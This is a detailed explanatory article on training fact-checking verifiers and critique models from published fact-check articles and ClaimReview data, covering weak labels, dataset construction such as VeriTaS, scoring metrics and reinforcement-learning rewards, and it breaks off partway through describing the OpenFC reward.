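# Training critique and verification models on published fact-check articles

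## What a fact-check article contains and why its labels are weak

Fact-checking organisations publish articles that weigh the evidence on a public claim and rate it. PolitiFact, an American site that began in 2007 inside the *Tampa Bay Times*, has an online archive of more than 25,000 fact-checks, according to the thesis *In Crowd Veritas* (2025). Researchers in natural language processing use such articles to train models that rate new claims, explain ratings or point out errors in text written by another model. The articles already include ratings, so researchers don't have to pay for labels. But journalists wrote the articles for readers, and a rating that is useful to readers can still be a poor training label.

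### The four parts of an article

*Generating Grounded Responses to Counter Misinformation via Learning Efficient Fine-Grained Critiques* (Xu, Zhang and Deng, 2025) divides a fact-check article into a claim, the evidence journalists gathered to check it, a verdict (the rating), and a written explanation supporting the verdict. Its example starts with a statement by Michelle Ananda-Rajah, an Australian Labor MP.

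She claimed, "We have, tonight, 122,000 people sleeping rough," and added that 80 per cent of them were women and one in seven were 12 or younger. The evidence is official figures showing that 122,494 people in Australia were homeless on census night, but only 7,636 of them were sleeping rough. Men made up 66 per cent of the rough sleepers, and children under 12 made up about 3 per cent (208 people). The verdict is "false". Xu and colleagues give an example of the explanation a journalist might write: "only 7,636 people were sleeping rough".

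Her number was nearly right for everyone counted as homeless under the official definition, which covers far more than sleeping outdoors. The 2021 census breakdown published by the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) in *Homelessness and homelessness services* (2025) includes 47,895 people in severely crowded dwellings and 24,291 in supported accommodation. A program that only searched official statistics for a figure near 122,000 would find one and accept the claim. Sources can also disagree slightly. Men make up 57 per cent of all homeless people in the example's evidence text, but 56 per cent in the AIHW's figures. A model trained on the example therefore learns to judge whether a claim agrees with the evidence text, which is close to judging whether it is true but not always the same.

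Published articles don't divide neatly into four labelled parts. In AAP FactCheck's *Labor MP mistaken on homelessness figures*, journalists examined another statement by the same MP, that older women are the fastest-growing homeless group. When they asked her office for evidence, a representative said she had meant that women over 55 were the "fastest-growing group experiencing homelessness", and pointed to an article on a university news site. The journalists also consulted the official definition of homelessness and the census rates. Anyone making a training record from this article has to decide whether the claim is what the MP said in the interview or what her office said she had meant.

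### What each part can train

A verifier is a model that takes a claim, usually with evidence, and predicts a verdict. To train one, researchers give it, for example, the claim about rough sleepers and the census figures, and adjust it towards the answer "false". They repeat this with thousands of other articles, each with its own verdict. The verdict is the only part of an article that the verifier has to produce.

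The explanation can train a model to write justifications, which explain why a claim received its verdict. The model again gets the claim and the evidence, but the target is now the journalist's text. In *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2022) say a justification has to show how the evidence leads to the verdict and which assumptions the reasoning needs, not just list sources. They also want it to reflect the model's actual reasoning. This makes the journalist's text an odd target, because it records how the journalist reached the verdict, and the model may have reached it differently.

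A critique model reads a generated text and describes what is wrong with it. Fact-check articles contain no criticism of machine-written text, so Xu and colleagues create some by inserting a known error into the explanation. For example, a program that changes 7,636 to 122,494 can also generate the correction, which becomes the training target. Researchers copy the verdict and explanation directly from the article, but they generate the critique with a rule that no journalist has seen.

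Most research has gone into the verdict, which is the easiest part of a fact-check article to train on but contains the least of the journalist's work. *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* (Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos, 2023) analysed how 100 highly cited papers described the purpose of their systems. In 79.3 per cent of those descriptions, the system classified or scored the truth of claims, and in 6.9 per cent it produced justifications. Schlichtkrull and colleagues point out that good fact-checks are mainly about finding and explaining evidence, and that the verdict matters less.

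### Expert work, weak labels

Researchers often present this kind of data as free of human annotation, which means only that nobody labelled examples for the model. Xu and colleagues write that their critique models do not require "human-annotated critiques". Vlachos and Riedel (2014), in *Fact Checking*, an early paper that drew its data from fact-checking sites, wrote of obtaining labelled statements "at no annotation cost", apart from judging which ones suited the task. The fact-checks themselves still took people a great deal of work. Guo and colleagues report that one claim can take a professional several hours or days, and Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, remarked that a verdict requires "extensive training in journalism".

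In a conventional project, researchers write guidelines, pay annotators to apply them, and measure how often the annotators agree. When researchers use fact-checks, they take what the newsroom produced and can only inspect it afterwards. Wang reviewed a random sample of the analysis reports in his collection of PolitiFact statements and agreed with the reporters at a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. That is good agreement, but Wang had read the reporters' arguments before deciding whether he agreed.

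A weak label is a training label that researchers take from an existing source or generate by a rule, rather than having an annotator assign it for the task, so it is prone to error. The idea extends well beyond fact-checking. *Snorkel* (2017) describes a system that lets users combine many such sources, including text patterns, rules of thumb, knowledge bases and crowdsourced labels. One common form is distant supervision, in which a program labels examples by linking them to an existing resource. *NoiseBench* (2024) traces the approach to *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data* (Mintz, Bills and colleagues, 2009). In the task that *NoiseBench* covers, finding names in text, a program matches each name to an entry in a knowledge base and copies the entry's type.

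The resource for the data discussed here is the fact-check article. If somebody on social media repeats the claim about 122,000 rough sleepers, a program can link the post to the article and label the post "false" as well. But the label is only as reliable as the link. A post about 122,000 *homeless* people would be true but look almost identical, so the program could label it "false" by mistake.

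Labels from ready-made tools, such as a program that scores the sentiment of product reviews, contain "much noise", according to *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022). A fact-checker's verdict is far more careful, but it is a weak label because the journalist was answering a reader's question and had a whole article to do it. Vlachos and Riedel cite a claim by George Osborne, then Britain's chancellor, that real household disposable income was rising. Channel 4's fact-checkers rated this half true. Income had risen in the latest quarter and between 2011 and 2012, but it had fallen between the previous four quarters and the latest four. Readers of the article can see which comparison gives which answer, but a verifier that gets only the sentence and the label "half true" cannot distinguish a claim that is partly wrong from one that is right on one reading and wrong on another.

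Such a label can also mislead a model in more mechanical ways. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that the claim text in ClaimReview, a web markup format that publishers use to state the claim and verdict in machine-readable form, is often malformed or reveals the verdict. Fact-checkers use different rating scales, with verdicts such as "half true", "legend" and "three Pinocchios", and researchers who merge these scales into one lose distinctions that the journalists meant to draw. Some of the evidence that researchers collect is leaked, meaning that it contains or reflects the fact-checker's finding and would not have existed when the claim was new, so a model can copy the answer from it. Journalists also mostly check claims that turn out to be false or misleading, so a model gets a skewed sample of what people say.

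### Scoring a verifier when one verdict dominates

That imbalance affects measurement as well as training. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) started with 23,495 PolitiFact items and dropped every claim that did not come from a public figure, chiefly social media posts, because PolitiFact had rated most of those as fake. This left 17,856 items. If the posts had stayed in, a model could have scored better by answering "false" more often.

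Suppose 90 of 100 claims are false and 10 are true. Model A answers "false" every time and gets 90 right. Model B recognises 81 of the false claims and 6 of the true ones, so it gets 87 right. Model A has higher accuracy, the share of correct answers, even though it cannot tell a true claim from a false one.

Macro-F1 corrects for this. For each class it starts from precision, the share of the model's answers of that class that are correct, and recall, the share of the claims in that class that the model finds. The F1 score combines the two:

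F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Model B labels 15 claims "true", 6 of them correctly, for a precision of 0.40. There are 10 true claims, so its recall is 0.60 and its F1 for "true" is 0.48. Model A finds no true claims, so its F1 for "true" is zero. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes equally, so the 10 true claims count as much as the 90 false ones.

| | Accuracy | F1 for "false" | F1 for "true" | Macro-F1 |
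|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Model B | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

Macro-F1 is more sensitive than accuracy to single examples in the rare class. If B found one more true claim, its accuracy would rise by 0.01 but its macro-F1 by about 0.03. One wrong label in that class can have a similarly large effect on macro-F1, which is a problem when the labels are weak.

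### The first datasets

Vlachos and Riedel built their dataset in 2014 from two sites, PolitiFact and the fact-checking blog of the British broadcaster Channel 4. They aligned the two rating schemes on a five-point scale from true to false, and recorded who had made each statement and when. They then removed statements about causes or the future, statements that did not concern facts, and statements whose verdicts relied on material that was not online, such as personal communications. They kept 106 of the 221 statements they examined. Later papers, including Wang's, often give the dataset's size as 221.

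They also considered using the journalists' written analyses, which they thought could teach a model how to combine evidence into a verdict, but left them out because the wording gave the verdict away. For instance, one analysis of a claim about barristers' pay mentioned a figure's "handy effect", and a model could predict the verdict from the sarcasm alone.

A hundred statements are far too few to train on, and the next collections were also small. *Automated Fact Checking* (2018), a survey, describes a 2016 competition involving the British charity Full Fact that released 90 labelled claims. Emergent, a dataset from the same year, had 300 rumours. Wang's LIAR dataset of 2017 was the first such dataset large enough for machine learning, with 12,836 statements that PolitiFact had rated over about a decade. It has six labels, from "pants on fire" to "true". One of them is "barely true", which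 PolitiFact had renamed "mostly false" in 2011 because readers might misinterpret it.

LIAR is fairly balanced, with between 2,063 and 2,638 statements for every label except "pants on fire", which has 1,050. Wang therefore reported plain accuracy, having found that it gave similar results to F1. Always guessing the most common label was right for 20.8 per cent of the test statements. His best model, which also used details about the speaker and the setting, reached 27.4 per cent. Three years earlier, Vlachos and Riedel had argued that a statement alone does not contain the knowledge needed to check it. PolitiFact's articles linked to their sources, but LIAR gave models no evidence to read, so a verifier had little to use beyond the claim's phrasing and the speaker's record.

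Later collections covered more sites and included more of each article. Guo and colleagues list MultiFC (2019), with 36,534 claims rated on scales of 2 to 27 labels, and X-Fact (2021), with 31,189 claims in many languages. For *VeriTaS*, Rothermel and colleagues could start from about 398,000 ClaimReview entries published between January 2016 and March 2026.

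## Turning published articles into training records

A ClaimReview entry is a few lines of metadata, so it leaves out most of what a model could learn from a fact-check. Creating a fuller training record requires fetching the article, identifying the exact claim the journalists examined, and converting the newsroom's rating into a label that means the same thing for every publisher. Rothermel and colleagues automated these steps to build VeriTaS, a benchmark that tests fact-checking systems on claims newer than the systems' training data. The same steps would also produce training records, and the team published counts for each step, so VeriTaS is a good case for examining what fully automatic labelling keeps and loses.

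The released set has 25,000 claims in 54 languages, with 1,000 for each quarter from the start of 2020 to the start of 2026. The team built it in seven stages.

| Stage | Left after the stage | What the team dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding reviews | 398,000 reviews | 1,200 with a claim dated later than its own fact-check |
| 2. Filtering publishers | 335,000 reviews | 64,000 from publishers outside two professional networks |
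| 3. Scraping articles | 208,000 articles | 16,100 that were inaccessible or too short |
| 4. Recovering the original post | 94,000 reviews | 105,000 with no retrievable post |
| 5. Normalising the claim | 72,000 claims | 480 that failed an automatic check |
| 6. Scoring the verdict | 36,000 claims | 318 on which the scoring models disagreed |
| 7. Generating corrected claims | 17,000 corrected claims | 7,300 that nobody would be likely to share, 3,100 on which the models disagreed, 178 that still scored too low |

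The totals shrink partly because, from stage 3 onwards, the team stopped processing reviews once it had enough claims, which left more than 100,000 articles unscraped. Apart from this, the large losses came at stages 2 and 4. If the remaining reviews yielded claims at the same rate as the processed ones, roughly 145,000 of the 398,000 would end up as scored claims.

### Finding reviews and choosing publishers

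Publishers add ClaimReview markup to a fact-check's web page, with the claim and the rating in fields such as "claimReviewed" and "reviewRating". The format is part of Schema.org, a shared set of web standards that also covers films and recipes. A small group that included Glenn Kessler of *The Washington Post* developed the idea of ClaimReview in 2015, according to Poynter (2025). Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) describes it as "probably the largest structured data journalism project ever created".

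Rothermel and colleagues collected the entries from Google's fact-check database and Data Commons, a public data repository. They then downloaded the markup again from the publishers' own sites, in case it had changed. The entries came from 848 publishers. The team kept only reviews from publishers that had signed up to the International Fact-Checking Network or belonged to the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, and dropped the other 16 per cent as not credible.

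That filter is easy to automate, but it selects articles by publisher, so it excludes careful articles from publishers outside both networks and keeps mistaken ones from members.

### Recovering the article and the original post

ClaimReview doesn't include the justification for the rating, so the team scraped the articles. A small language model selected the main text of each page without rewriting it, leaving out cookie notices and advertisements.

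The team then looked for the place where the claim had appeared, usually a social media post, because a fact-checker's summary can differ from the original post and a claim about a photograph makes little sense without the photograph. Only 13.3 per cent of ClaimReview entries included this location. For the rest, a language model searched the article for links, including links to archive services such as Perma.cc that keep copies of web pages. The team could not retrieve any posts for 52.8 per cent of the reviews they processed at this stage.

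This probably tilts the data towards social media. Facebook accounts for 38.4 per cent of the places where the released claims appeared and X for 20.5 per cent. A remark in a radio interview, by contrast, may never have had a web page to download. The team also left out videos longer than five minutes. Anyone training a text-only verifier could skip this stage and keep about twice as many reviews, but would have to trust the publisher's wording of each claim.

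### Rewriting the claim

The wording in the claim field is often a poor training input. Google used to show this field in search results next to the rating and a link to the article, so the wording didn't have to make sense on its own.

In an invented example, a post says that the city of Northfield opened ten new libraries in 2024, and a fact-checker enters the claim as "Viral post misleadingly boasts of ten new libraries". The word "misleadingly" reveals the verdict, and a verifier trained on thousands of such entries could score well by learning which adverbs fact-checkers use. Even without the adverb, the entry describes a post instead of stating something about libraries, and it omits the city and year.

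Claim normalisation means rewriting a claim so that it can be understood on its own and does not reveal its verdict. For VeriTaS, a language model did this after reading the article, the original post, and details such as who made the claim and when. In the invented case, it should write something like "The city of Northfield opened ten new public libraries in 2024." If the post had relied on a photograph, the new text would mention the photograph and the record would include it. Other models then rejected any claim that still revealed the verdict, lacked an image or video it needed, or was longer than 70 words. Only 480 claims failed this check, but people who later reviewed a sample found problems with about 5 per cent, mostly missing images or videos.

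A rewrite can also change what the verdict is about. Suppose the post had read "Ten new libraries! Northfield has never had so many." A model that keeps only the first sentence produces a true statement, but the fact-checker may have objected to the second. The rewriting model also receives the article, including its verdict, so it might turn a vague boast into a claim that the article clearly refutes.

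Rothermel and colleagues tested how much the choice of model mattered by regenerating 689 claims with a different model family. The wording differed slightly, but the core assertions stayed the same and the verdict scores hardly changed. Normalisation therefore seems stable across model families, although two models could still make the same mistake about what an article was checking.

### Putting the verdict on a common scale

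The simplest way to merge rating scales is a lookup table that converts "three Pinocchios" to "false" and "half true" to a middle value. For VeriTaS, instead, four large language models from different companies read the article and scored the claim on up to four properties. *Media authenticity* is whether an image or video is genuine, and *media contextualisation* is whether it shows what the claim says it shows. *Veracity* is whether the text is true. *Context coverage* is whether the claim avoids giving a false impression by omission.

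Each score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means there is not enough information to decide. A score below −1/3 counts as negative and one above 1/3 as positive. The team averaged the four models' scores for each property. A claim's overall score, called its *integrity*, is the lowest of its scores for contextualisation, veracity and context coverage. Claims with positive integrity are "intact" and those with negative integrity are "compromised".

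Suppose the fact-checker rated the Northfield claim "half true" because the city did open ten libraries in 2024 but closed fourteen in the same year. The claim has no image, so scoring starts with veracity:

- Veracity: the models give 1, 1, 1 and 2/3, for a mean of 0.92. This is positive, so they go on to the next property.
- Context coverage: they give −2/3, −2/3, −2/3 and −1, for a mean of −0.75.
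- Integrity: the lower of the two means is −0.75, so the claim is compromised.

The record now shows where the claim fails and includes a short justification, which a model condensed from the four models' explanations. Another "half true" claim could fail differently. If a councillor said that Northfield had opened ten libraries and abolished late fees, and the fees still existed, the models would probably give the claim a negative score only for veracity. A lookup table would treat both claims alike. Scoring either claim 0 would also be wrong, because the middle of this scale stands for missing information, and the fact-checker had plenty of information in both cases.

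The filter tends to remove claims with more than one fair reading, including some rated "half true". The team discarded any claim on which the models' scores differed by more than 1. George Osborne's claim about household income, for example, was right on one comparison and wrong on another. If one model followed the first reading and gave 2/3 while another followed the second and gave −2/3, their scores would differ by 4/3 and the claim would be discarded. The team lists such ambiguity as a problem for future work.

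Claims that mislead only by omission are also rare in the released set. Of its 12,453 compromised claims, 192 (under 2 per cent) had a negative score for context coverage. The sampling may explain part of this, since the team favoured claims with images or videos. Or the scoring models may tend to label a misleading claim false before assessing its context.

### Corrected claims

Only about 0.3 per cent of ClaimReviews lead to an intact claim. To balance the set, Rothermel and colleagues used language models to generate about 32,000 corrected versions of compromised claims, based on the justification for each failing score. The Northfield claim might become "Northfield opened ten public libraries in 2024 but closed fourteen."

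Models then checked whether each corrected claim still matched its images and whether anyone would plausibly share it. They rejected 23.1 per cent on the second test, some for being too specific. The four scoring models rated the rest again, and the team kept those that now scored above 1/3.

Half of the released claims are intact, but a language model wrote nearly all of those. These corrected claims might have a recognisable style, such as more qualifications and exact figures, and a verifier could learn to answer "true" to any claim in that style. The team checked for this shortcut but had only 147 original intact claims for comparison. GPT-5.2 correctly classified 71.4 per cent of the originals and 66.3 per cent of the corrected claims, while Gemini 3 Pro correctly classified 88.4 and 83.7 per cent. By this measure the corrected claims were slightly harder, although GPT-5.2's scores for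 them were closer to the target on average.

That is more reassuring for a benchmark than for training. Neither model had trained on VeriTaS, and a verifier trained on thousands of labelled, corrected claims is much more likely to pick up their style. The team acknowledge that fine-tuning might exploit such patterns.

### What the human check tested

To validate the scores, the team recruited 12 people with at least graduate-level education in computer science. It later recruited a larger group through the crowdsourcing site Prolific, where 24 of 46 recruits passed the screening. At least two people, all fluent in the claim's language, scored each claim on the same properties the models had scored.

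On integrity, people and models agreed on 97.5 per cent of 204 claims when the scale had three bins (negative, uncertain and positive). With seven bins, which also capture confidence, agreement fell to 69.1 per cent. For example, a score of −1 from a person and −2/3 from the models counted as a match with three bins but not with seven. Very few claims fall in the uncertain middle (94 of the 25,000 in the release), so the three-bin figure mostly measures whether people and models agreed on whether the fact-checker found something wrong.

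The annotators read the fact-check article before scoring, so the check tests fidelity to the article, not whether the verdict is true. If a journalist had misread a statistic, the models and annotators would have repeated the error, and the team would have counted it as agreement. Wang's high agreement with PolitiFact's reporters has the same limitation. To test the verdicts, annotators would have to investigate the claims without seeing the article, which is the expensive work this kind of data is meant to avoid.

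The 97.5 per cent figure may also be somewhat high, because in the first phase the team dismissed annotations when the scores differed by more than 1, which probably removed some of the hardest claims. People and models agreed at least as well on veracity and context coverage as on integrity, but the scores for images and videos were less reliable. People and models agreed on whether an image or video was genuine in 72.8 per cent of cases with three bins and only 37.0 per cent with seven. Staged scenes and screenshots of fake pictures caused some of the difficulty, since a screenshot can be genuine even when the picture in it is not. These labels would be much noisier training data for a fake-image detector than the 97.5 per cent figure suggests.

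The whole process cost about $16,500 in fees for commercial models, or 66 cents per released claim, and used about 2,900 GPU hours for the one model the team ran themselves.

### Keeping the publishers' own fields

Most collections involve far less rewriting. *MMM-Fact* (Xu and Ding, 2025) gathered 147,094 entries from four fact-checking sites (FactCheck.org, PolitiFact, Snopes and Poynter) and one news outlet, Nasdaq, and kept 125,449 of them (85 per cent). Each record has the claim, author, date, images and full article from the publisher's page, plus a generated summary, a topic and a label. A program also pairs every link in the article with the sentence around it, to serve as evidence.

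Xu and Ding lost much less data than the VeriTaS team because they didn't need to recover posts or rewrite claims. But the publishers' faults stay in the data, and the cleaning rules add others. Xu and Ding removed every claim shorter than 40 characters, which would exclude "The moon landing was faked." Their generated summaries end with the verdict in brackets, so a verifier given a summary as input also gets the answer.

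The labels are a bigger problem. A program searches the publisher's rating for known words and converts it to "true", "false" or "not enough information". Any rating without a known word also becomes "not enough information", so that label can mean either that the journalists could not settle the question or that they settled it in words missing from the program's list. A verifier trained on these records would learn to express doubt about some claims that fact-checkers had firmly rejected. Nasdaq, one of the two largest sources in the set, makes this worse because it isn't a fact-checking organisation, and the paper does not explain how its stories come to have verdicts. Xu and Ding checked a random 15 per cent of the data by hand but report no error rate.

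Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025) took more care over the mapping in *FACTors*, a dataset of 118,112 fact-checked claims from 39 organisations. They used the ClaimReview fields wherever a page had them. For publishers with neither the markup nor a clearly marked claim and rating, they used the page's title and description, which often reveal the verdict. One title begins "No, HAARP can't create floods", referring to an American research programme that studies the upper atmosphere. They deleted 105 stock phrases, such as "Here's the truth", but a list of phrases won't catch every headline that begins with "No".

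For the verdicts, they first took 68 short ratings, which covered 72,309 fact-checks, and mapped them by hand to a six-way scale. They then trained a language model, RoBERTa, to predict the rating from the article's text, and used it to label the remaining 45,800 or so. The model was right on 84.9 per cent of held-out examples. At that rate it would have mislabelled about 6,900 of the rest, and the team reviewed by hand only the 1,564 predictions with the lowest confidence. The true error rate could be higher, because the held-out examples came from fact-checks with short, standard ratings, and six of the organisations had no ratings of that kind.

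In *RealFactBench*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) also kept claims from fact-checking sites in their original short form. They filtered more than 10,000 claims down to about 4,000, partly by having language models reject those that were hard to check. Two doctoral students and a specialist then reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen claims from the full benchmark, which also includes claims from older datasets. The benchmark has only two labels, true and false, so a "half true" claim must be given one of them or dropped.

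The VeriTaS approach gives a verifier cleaner inputs and more informative labels, while the publishers' fields provide more records and stay closer to what the journalists wrote. A researcher who keeps both the raw and the rewritten claim could measure how much a verifier benefits from wording that gives away the verdict.

### Whether the supply will last

All of these methods depend on fact-checkers continuing to publish articles, and the VeriTaS method also depends on them continuing to add markup. In June 2025 Google announced that it would stop using ClaimReview markup in its search results, and in September it removed the format from the reports it gives website owners. Google (2025) said that search displays of this kind were "not commonly used" and that the change did not affect uses of the markup outside Search. Full Fact, which had received Google funding for its technical tools,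 said fact-checkers had no warning.

The data are still available. Google's *Fact Check Tools API* documents an interface for searching fact-checks and another for publishers to add markup, which also feeds Data Commons. Google also planned to keep its public fact-check search page, according to Indicator, quoted in beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview*. Rothermel and colleagues collected reviews published through March 2026, nine months after Google's announcement. Because the format is open, researchers can also read the markup directly from publishers' pages.

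But publishers now have less reason to add ClaimReview markup. Rothermel and colleagues' count of new ClaimReviews rose until the first quarter of 2025 and has fallen since. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States that January, and Google made its announcement the following quarter. The count does not show whether fact-checkers wrote fewer articles or just tagged fewer of them.

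Meta's decisions may matter more than Google's in the long run, because Meta pays for fact-checks and Google got them free. The Australian service AAP FactCheck has a contract with Meta that expires at the end of 2026, and the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) doubted that the service would outlast it. In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes, which let users add context to posts, in 16 Latin American countries. Begeek's *Meta veut remplacer le fact-checking par les Community Notes* (2026) reported that fact-checking officially continues there for now, but Bell's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026) reported that Meta had suggested its work with fact-checkers could end. Meta's Oversight Board asked the company not to replace fact-checking with the notes, according to Geo News' *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking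 with Community Notes* (2026).

Community Notes would be a poor replacement for fact-check articles as training data. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered 3 per cent of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. Begeek identifies the site as that of the news agency AFP, which is also the largest source of claims in VeriTaS, with 24.8 per cent. A note also lacks the full article and the rating that these methods turn into labels. The outlook for fact-check articles is uncertain but not hopeless. Jacobson (2026), in *At GlobalFact, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*, reported that fact-checkers faced money trouble and government obstacles but felt that their profession had survived.

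### Who may reuse the articles

No single licence covers this material. Google's terms of service apply to anyone who gets claims and ratings through its interfaces, but the articles belong to their publishers. Altuncu and colleagues publicly released the claims, ratings and web addresses but left out the full texts to avoid infringing copyright. Rothermel and colleagues restrict VeriTaS to eligible researchers who request access, partly for copyright reasons. Xu and Ding distribute the full articles in MMM-Fact, and report that they followed each site's usage terms and its robots.txt file, which lists the pages crawlers may visit. Permission to crawl a page does not necessarily include permission to republish it, so people who train on MMM-Fact should check the publishers' terms.

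Altuncu and colleagues could not collect articles from Reuters, which blocks scraping, or from *The Washington Post*, which has a paywall. Anyone who wants to train a model on the full text of the articles they did collect has to download it again from the original sites. Some pages will be gone by then. The VeriTaS team found 8,800 articles that they could no longer open.

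## Training verifiers on the verdicts

The older approach trains a classifier to read a fixed text and pick a verdict label. Some newer verifiers search the web and are rewarded for reaching the published verdict. In both cases, a verifier can get a high score by checking claims well or by predicting how fact-checkers rate them, and it is hard to tell which it is doing.

### The task and its loss

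Let c be a claim, E the evidence and y a verdict from a fixed list, such as "true", "partly true" and "false". The verifier produces a probability for every verdict on the list, written p(y | c, E), and its answer is the verdict with the highest probability. Researchers train it by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for N records is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(yᵢ | cᵢ, Eᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the recorded verdict on claim i, and the sum runs over all the records. Suppose a verifier reads the claim about 122,000 rough sleepers together with the census figures and gives "false", the recorded verdict, a probability of 0.7. That record adds −log 0.7, or 0.36, to the sum. If the probability were 0.1, it would add 2.30. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss.

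The formula treats every recorded verdict as correct, so a wrong label penalises a good answer. If a program has labelled the true post about 122,000 *homeless* people "false", a verifier that rightly gives "false" a probability of only 0.05 adds 3.00 to the sum, about eight times as much as in the first example.

### What the verifier reads

*Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* compares several inputs to a classifier on the same PolitiFact claims. The classifier was ModernBERT-large, a language model with 395 million parameters. Each row of the table adds one input to those above it.

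| Input | Accuracy, five labels | Accuracy, two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 29.6% | 66.6% |
| + setting, such as an interview or speech | 33.8% | 63.6% |
| + speaker | 35.0% | 65.2% |
| + search results | 39.2% | 71.8% |

With five labels, a model given only the claim did about as well as one that always answered "false" would have, since PolitiFact had rated 29.3 per cent of the claims false. Adding the setting and speaker together gained about 5 points. These details let a verifier learn a politician's track record, which helps on average but is not evidence about the claim itself. Search results added another 4 points. With two labels, they were the only addition that improved on the claim alone.

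Llama 3.3, a much larger model with 70 billion parameters, scored 40.5 per cent on five labels when given search results and one worked example, with no training on the verdicts. Training on thousands of verdicts therefore brought a small model roughly to the level of a large one without that training.

### Search results as evidence: MultiFC

Augenstein, Lioma and colleagues (2019) built *MultiFC*, the first large collection to pair fact-checkers' verdicts with search results. They gathered claims from 26 English-language fact-checking sites and kept 34,918 after dropping the rarest labels. They entered each claim word for word into Google and saved the top ten results, which could include the fact-check itself.

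The sites used 165 different labels, including "grass roots movement!" and "not the whole story". Augenstein and colleagues gave each label a vector l instead of mapping the labels onto one scale. Their model represents the claim and its evidence as a vector h and scores each label by the dot product l · h. It then converts the scores into probabilities, considering only the labels that the claim's own site uses. If two sites apply "distorts" and "mostly false" to similar claims, training tends to move the two vectors closer together, so examples from one site help the model predict labels for the other. Separate models for each site had an average macro-F1 of 38.8 per cent. A shared model without label vectors reached 44.8 per cent, and one with them reached 49.2 per cent, the best result in the study.

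The search results helped only when the model could weight each one separately. A model that averaged all ten snippets had a macro-F1 of 24.8 per cent, slightly below the 25.3 per cent for the claim alone. The best model learned a weight for each snippet from the verdicts alone, since nobody had marked which snippets were useful. This raised macro-F1 to 44.1 per cent, and adding details such as the speaker and topic tags raised it to 49.2 per cent.

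That headline figure overstates the model's performance because it is an average that weights every site equally. The model scored perfectly on five small sites, where Augenstein and colleagues found that the wording of the claim often revealed the verdict. Those sites supplied about 1.5 per cent of the claims but five of the 26 scores. Without them, the average falls to about 37 per cent. On the largest source, which supplied 44 per cent of the claims, macro-F1 was 27.6 per cent.

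### The fact-checker's own sources: WatClaimCheck

Premise evidence is the set of source documents that the fact-checker cited, not the fact-check article itself. Khan, Wang and Poupart (2022), in *WatClaimCheck*, collected it for 33,721 claims from eight fact-checking organisations. They followed the links in each article, downloaded the cited pages and dropped claims with fewer than two pages. They also reduced the organisations' 86 ratings to three: true, partly true/false, and false.

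The cited pages were too long for the classifier to read in full, and nobody had marked the important sentences. Since journalists paraphrase the key parts of their sources in their fact-checks, Khan and colleagues trained a retrieval model to match each claim with sentences from its own fact-check rather than from other fact-checks. They then used that model to pick sentences from the cited pages.

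With these sentences, the classifier RoBERTa reached a macro-F1 of 58.0 per cent. When a simpler method picked sentences by the words they shared with the claim, RoBERTa's best score was 56.3 per cent. The best classifier that read the fact-check article reached 82.1 per cent, which the team treated as an upper limit. The 24-point gap corresponds to most of the journalist's work, which is finding the relevant passages in several documents and working out what they imply together.

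Even 58.0 per cent overstates how well a verifier would do in daily use, because the team split the claims at random, so claims about the same election or epidemic could appear in both training and test data. When they instead trained on earlier claims and tested on claims from the next six months, scores were significantly lower. They recommend that others test verifiers this way.

### Rewarding a model for the right verdict

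In both of these datasets, researchers fixed the pool of evidence before training. A journalist chooses each search after seeing what the last one found, and *OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to work in a similar way. At each step, the model writes a short piece of reasoning and then runs a search, opens a page, or stops and gives a verdict of "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information". It can make up to 30 tool calls (searches and page visits) per claim. To keep out leaked evidence, the tools block known fact-checking sites and any page dated after the claim.

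Cross-entropy on the verdict alone can't teach a model how to search, so the team began with demonstrations. A 30-billion-parameter search model worked through claims while GPT-5.1, without access to the verdicts, reviewed its steps and corrected the poor ones. The team kept 4,361 attempts that ended in the right verdict after more than three tool calls, and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate them.

The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at each claim, a program scores them, and training makes the steps in the better attempts more likely. The claims came from three datasets:

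| Dataset | Claims in the second stage | Where the verdicts come from |
|---|---|---|
| QuanTemp++ | 4,689 | directly from fact-checks |
| AVeriTeC | 2,408 | annotators, working on claims from fact-checking sites |
| SciFact | 386 | expert annotators, working from research abstracts |

Nearly two thirds of these claims therefore have weak labels from journalists. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) introduces QuanTemp++, a dataset of about 15,500 claims involving numbers or dates, each labelled true, false or conflicting. To collect evidence, the team gave GPT-3.5 the fact-checker's explanation and had it write search queries to help verify the claim. They excluded results from more than 150 fact-checking sites and anything published after the claim.

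#### Choosing the claims

After the demonstration stage, Wang and colleagues had the model attempt each claim three times and dropped the claims it got right every time. This avoids using computing time on claims from which the model would learn little. After they balanced the labels, 7,483 claims remained, of which the model had solved 4,794 once or twice and 2,689 not at all.

When labels are weak, this filter tends to keep mislabelled claims and discard easy ones with correct labels, because a good verifier will repeatedly "fail" a claim whose label is wrong. The 2,689 claims that the model never solved are probably mislabelled more often than the rest.

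#### The reward

For each attempt, the reward is

R = R_outcome + w × R_tool + R_format

R_outcome is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. R_format is 0.05 if the output follows the required format. R_tool is a bonus of at most 0.15 for efficient searching, and w determines how much of that bonus the attempt gets.

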